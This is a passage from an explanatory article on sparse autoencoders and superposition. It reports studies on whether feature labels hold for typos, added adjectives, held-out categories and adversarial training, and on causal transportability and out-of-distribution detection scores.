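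The activation itself still identifies the features. If at most two features are active and no strength is negative, each point in the plane is a unique combination of the arrows on either side of it. A decoder that has the three arrows can search for that combination and recover both strengths exactly.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the same comparison with 50 to 10,000 features. Their search method, FISTA, sets all feature strengths to zero for each input, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error while pushing small strengths to zero. Given the true dictionary, it worked at every size, and its estimates had an average correlation with the true strengths of at least 0.95 in the main results. The paper's conclusion gives a lower minimum of 0.83 for held-out combinations. A simple classifier using these estimates correctly predicted whether a chosen feature was above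 half strength in about 97 per cent of held-out cases.

Methods that had to learn the dictionary did much worse. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between estimating feature strengths with FISTA and improving the directions, reached 92 per cent accuracy on held-out combinations with up to 500 features, compared with 83 per cent for a linear classifier on the raw activations. With 10,000 features, the correlation between its estimated strengths and the true ones fell to about 0.3. SAEs had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

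An SAE's encoder estimates all the strengths in one step. Replacing it with FISTA, an iterative method, while keeping the trained dictionary hardly improved recovery, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. More data didn't help the SAEs either. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, a thousand training examples were enough to raise classical dictionary learning's correlation from about 0.5 to about 0.98, while the SAEs remained behind. Choi and colleagues had more success with thousands of artificial features by searching for the best combination of units on each input, so the problem of poor dictionaries may be solvable.

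The true directions did not fail in these experiments, so superposition alone is not enough to make every choice of units fail. In the example with 47 dimensions, at most ten features are active at once, so two competing descriptions of an activation together involve at most 20 directions. Any 20 random directions in 47 dimensions are linearly independent, so no two allowed inputs can produce the same activation. The features of every allowed input can therefore, in principle, be read exactly from its activation, even for combinations that nobody has seen. This is strong evidence against the broadest impossibility claim, but it depends on the features being directions and on few of them being active. Even with the true dictionary, a correlation of 0.83 is also compatible with large errors on some inputs.

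Nobody knows the true dictionary for a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare how well different representations worked for text classification. On Pythia-70M, average accuracy was 92.2 per cent for both raw activations and SAE units, and 92.4 per cent for classical dictionary learning, a difference too small to mean much. On Gemma-2-2B, classical dictionary learning beat the SAE on all eight datasets, averaging 95.8 per cent against 94.6 for the SAE and 95.6 for raw activations. These tests show that classical dictionary learning is practical with 16,384 directions, but not that it works on new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations.

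### Typos and the number of active units

The held-out combinations had no more active features than the training data, but messier inputs might. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories without spelling mistakes, and trained an SAE on each of its eight layers. They then put one typo in each of a growing share of the words. The number of different SAE units that fired over a story rose almost linearly with that share. With a typo in every word, the number in the sixth layer was nearly 30 per cent higher than for clean text.

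Typos also made larger models perform worse. When 5 per cent of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, contained a typo, accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3 to 86.5 per cent for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. More units in an SAE for Llama became active as typos increased. The network itself performed worse on these inputs, so the analyst's choice of units can't be the whole problem.

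If the extra units stand for features that are active at the same time, typos bring a layer closer to the limit on how many features anyone can read at once. With a million features in random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 26 of them active, the chance that at least one reading is off by more than ½ is about 0.03 per cent, by Vompa's estimate. If about 30 per cent more features are active, 34 in all, the estimated chance rises to about 4 per cent. A layer that is readable on clean text could therefore become unreliable on text with typos.

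However, the study doesn't show that this happens. It counted the units activated across a whole text, and that count would also rise if each word activated as many units as before but shared fewer of them with other words. The extra units may also be an artefact of the SAE. An SAE trained only on clean text has no unit for a misspelling, so it may have to approximate the misspelling with several unrelated units, even if the network represents it with a single direction.

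Suresh and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect by adjusting Llama so that its unit activations on error-filled speech transcripts moved towards the average for clean text. The share of questions it answered exactly rose from 49.5 to 58.3 per cent. But the same adjustment raised its score on clean text from 60.0 to 67.9 per cent, so most of the improvement may be unrelated to unfamiliar input.

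### How one adjective changes the active units

Even in ordinary text, units that are active for a noun can switch off when adjectives are added. This is surprising because we would expect "yellow shovel" to keep the units for "shovel" active and add others for the colour. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested 200 nouns in sentences such as "This is a shovel", adding up to five adjectives to each and recording which units were active on the noun. Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the units active for the bare noun switched off, and more switched off as adjectives were added. The pattern was broadly similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

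When Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers of Gemma 3 270M, up to about 60 per cent of the units lost in middle layers fired there, usually on the noun itself. In the layer where these units went silent, around 80 per cent of their readings on the noun were close to zero rather than strongly negative, so a small change in the activation may have been enough to switch them off.

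Bolik and colleagues think interference from the adjective's features is unlikely to explain losses this large. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed similar losses.

Some of the noun's units probably should switch off when "yellow" is added. The word before "shovel" changes from "a" to "yellow", so a unit for nouns that directly follow an article should no longer be active. The range of 20 to 60 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of the noun's units that wrongly switched off. Automated descriptions fitted the units that switched off slightly less well than those that stayed active, but these scores don't show how many of the switched-off units' concepts were still present.

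### A category missing from the training data

An input may also belong to a whole category that was missing from the dictionary's training data. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from DINOv3, an image model, for ten categories of images. They then trained new SAEs without one of those categories, the tench, a freshwater fish.

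A single unit in an SAE that limits the number of active units detected tench with an F1 score of 0.98 when tench was included. When it was left out, the best combination of units scored 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. The combination that scored 0.74 found only 61 per cent of the tench pictures, though 94 per cent of the pictures it picked out showed tench.

A linear classifier on the image model's activations separated tench from the other nine categories almost perfectly, so the failure did not come from the model's representation. A combination of units learned from other categories could still detect most tench pictures, but the researchers used labelled pictures of tench to choose that combination. An analyst who didn't know to look for tench would see only units with other labels firing together.

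Choosing units that stay inactive on unfamiliar inputs, as an analyst might prefer, can make detection of familiar categories less accurate. Zhang and colleagues chose combinations of units to exclude artificial unfamiliar points, most of which were easy to exclude. As they put more weight on exclusion, the error on familiar pictures rose from 4.1 to 6.6 per cent for ReLU SAEs and from 1.9 to 4.9 per cent for SAEs that limit the number of active units.

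### Superposition and attacks

Adversarial examples are unfamiliar inputs too. Superposition was enough to make Stevinson and colleagues' small networks vulnerable to them. If superposition is also the main cause of this vulnerability in other networks, training a network to resist adversarial examples should reduce its superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues tested this prediction in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025).

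They first needed a way to measure superposition without knowing the true features. They trained an SAE on a layer, calculated each unit's share pᵢ of the total activation, and combined the shares into an effective number of features:

F = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

Four units with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one unit has 97 per cent and the others have 1 per cent each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In toy networks, this measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated directly from the weights.

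Training on attacked images sometimes raised F, the number of effective features, and sometimes lowered it. F up to doubled in networks that had to distinguish only two categories, but fell by up to 60 per cent in networks that had to distinguish ten. It tended to rise in wide networks and fall in narrow ones. A network can therefore become harder to attack while storing more features in the same number of neurons.

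This is compatible with Stevinson and colleagues' result, since a network might resist attacks by separating the directions whose interference does the most harm, or by storing spare copies of important features. Bereska and colleagues' measure would not reliably detect either change, because it depends on how active each unit is, not on which directions overlap. So the number of features in a layer is a poor guide to how easily an attacker could make its units misfire.

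### What would justify carrying an interpretation over

Joshi and colleagues argue that causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, can help researchers work out in advance which findings should generalise. A researcher must first decide what kind of claim the evidence supports. For example, a unit may correlate with refusals, and changing it may affect how often the model refuses on average, but neither finding shows that the change would have made the model refuse a particular request it had obeyed. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

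The data also have to contain the right combinations of features. If every positive review in a dataset is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant, no analysis of those reviews can tell a unit for sentiment from a unit for topic. The analyst needs negative film reviews or positive restaurant reviews. Similarly, the readout that gave f₁ − f₃ looked perfect only because the training data never contained features 1 and 3 together.

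With suitable data, it is sometimes possible to calculate how an effect will change. Causal researchers call this problem transportability. In a simple case, the effect of a unit depends on the type of input, and only the mixture of types changes:

average effect on new data = sum over types of (effect for that type × its share of the new data)

Suppose that activating a unit raises the chance of refusal by 90 percentage points on English prompts and 30 points on French ones. If 90 per cent of the test prompts are English and the rest French, the average effect is 84 points. If 90 per cent of the new prompts are French and the rest English, the average should be 36 points, provided the effect within each language stays the same. We can't predict the effect on Arabic prompts without testing them or having a good reason to believe that the unit plays the same role there.

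To use a unit's label on new data, an analyst needs a separate test for each condition that could change the unit's role, and evidence that nothing else relevant has changed. Nobody has a complete list of those conditions for language models. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether transportability can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on.

### Detecting a breakdown when it happens

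If an analyst can't establish in advance that a label will hold, the next best thing is to notice when it fails. Suresh and colleagues combine two possible warning signs, poor reconstruction and unusual units, in what they call an energy score:

E = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + the sum of zᵢ × ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) over all units

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is now the share of training examples on which unit i fires. A unit that fires on one example in a thousand has a weight of about 6.9, and one that fires on one in ten has a weight of about 2.2, so rare units raise the score more.

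In GPT-2 small, putting typos in half the words raised the average score from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text. The score can therefore show that one collection of texts is less familiar than another, but it often can't classify a single text. The score was stable across SAEs with different starting weights, even though individual units differ between training runs.

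The pattern of active units can help identify unfamiliar inputs even when the number of active units is fixed. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained SAEs on several layers of two image classifiers. They compared each new picture's unit activations with the average for the category the classifier predicted. Low similarity suggests that the picture is unfamiliar.

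On a vision transformer, the method scored a familiar picture higher than one from an unfamiliar category 92.4 per cent of the time, averaged over eight datasets. The best of seven other methods reached 89.4 per cent. On ResNet-50, the lead was only 0.3 percentage points, 89.6 to 89.3 per cent. On the transformer, a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar pictures also accepted 26 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and 84 per cent in the hardest dataset.

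Error rates like these are a problem if unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 100 pictures in 100,000 were unfamiliar, the detector would flag about 74 of them and about 5,000 familiar ones, so only about one in 70 flagged pictures would be unfamiliar.

Karmacharya and colleagues also tested the labels directly by asking a vision-language model whether the labels of the most active units fitted each picture. The labels fitted unfamiliar pictures less often than familiar ones, especially in later layers. This may be partly because these SAEs normally activate a fixed number of units, whether or not any of them suits the picture.

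But a label can hold on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. The Golden Gate Bridge unit responds to pictures of the bridge, although its dictionary was trained only on text. The "starts with S" unit doesn't activate on "short", a common word. This kind of absorption doesn't increase the reconstruction error, and it reduces the number of active units, so none of these warning signs would reveal it.

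Reconstruction error reveals some failures. When features 1 and 3 are both fully active in the plane, the units that compute ReLU(f₁ − f₃) and ReLU(f₃ − f₁) both output zero. A unit pointing along w₂ also outputs zero, because the activation points in the opposite direction. The SAE's reconstruction is then zero, so the squared error is 1.

An analyst who already knows the concept could detect absorption by training a linear readout on labelled words and checking where it disagrees with the SAE unit.
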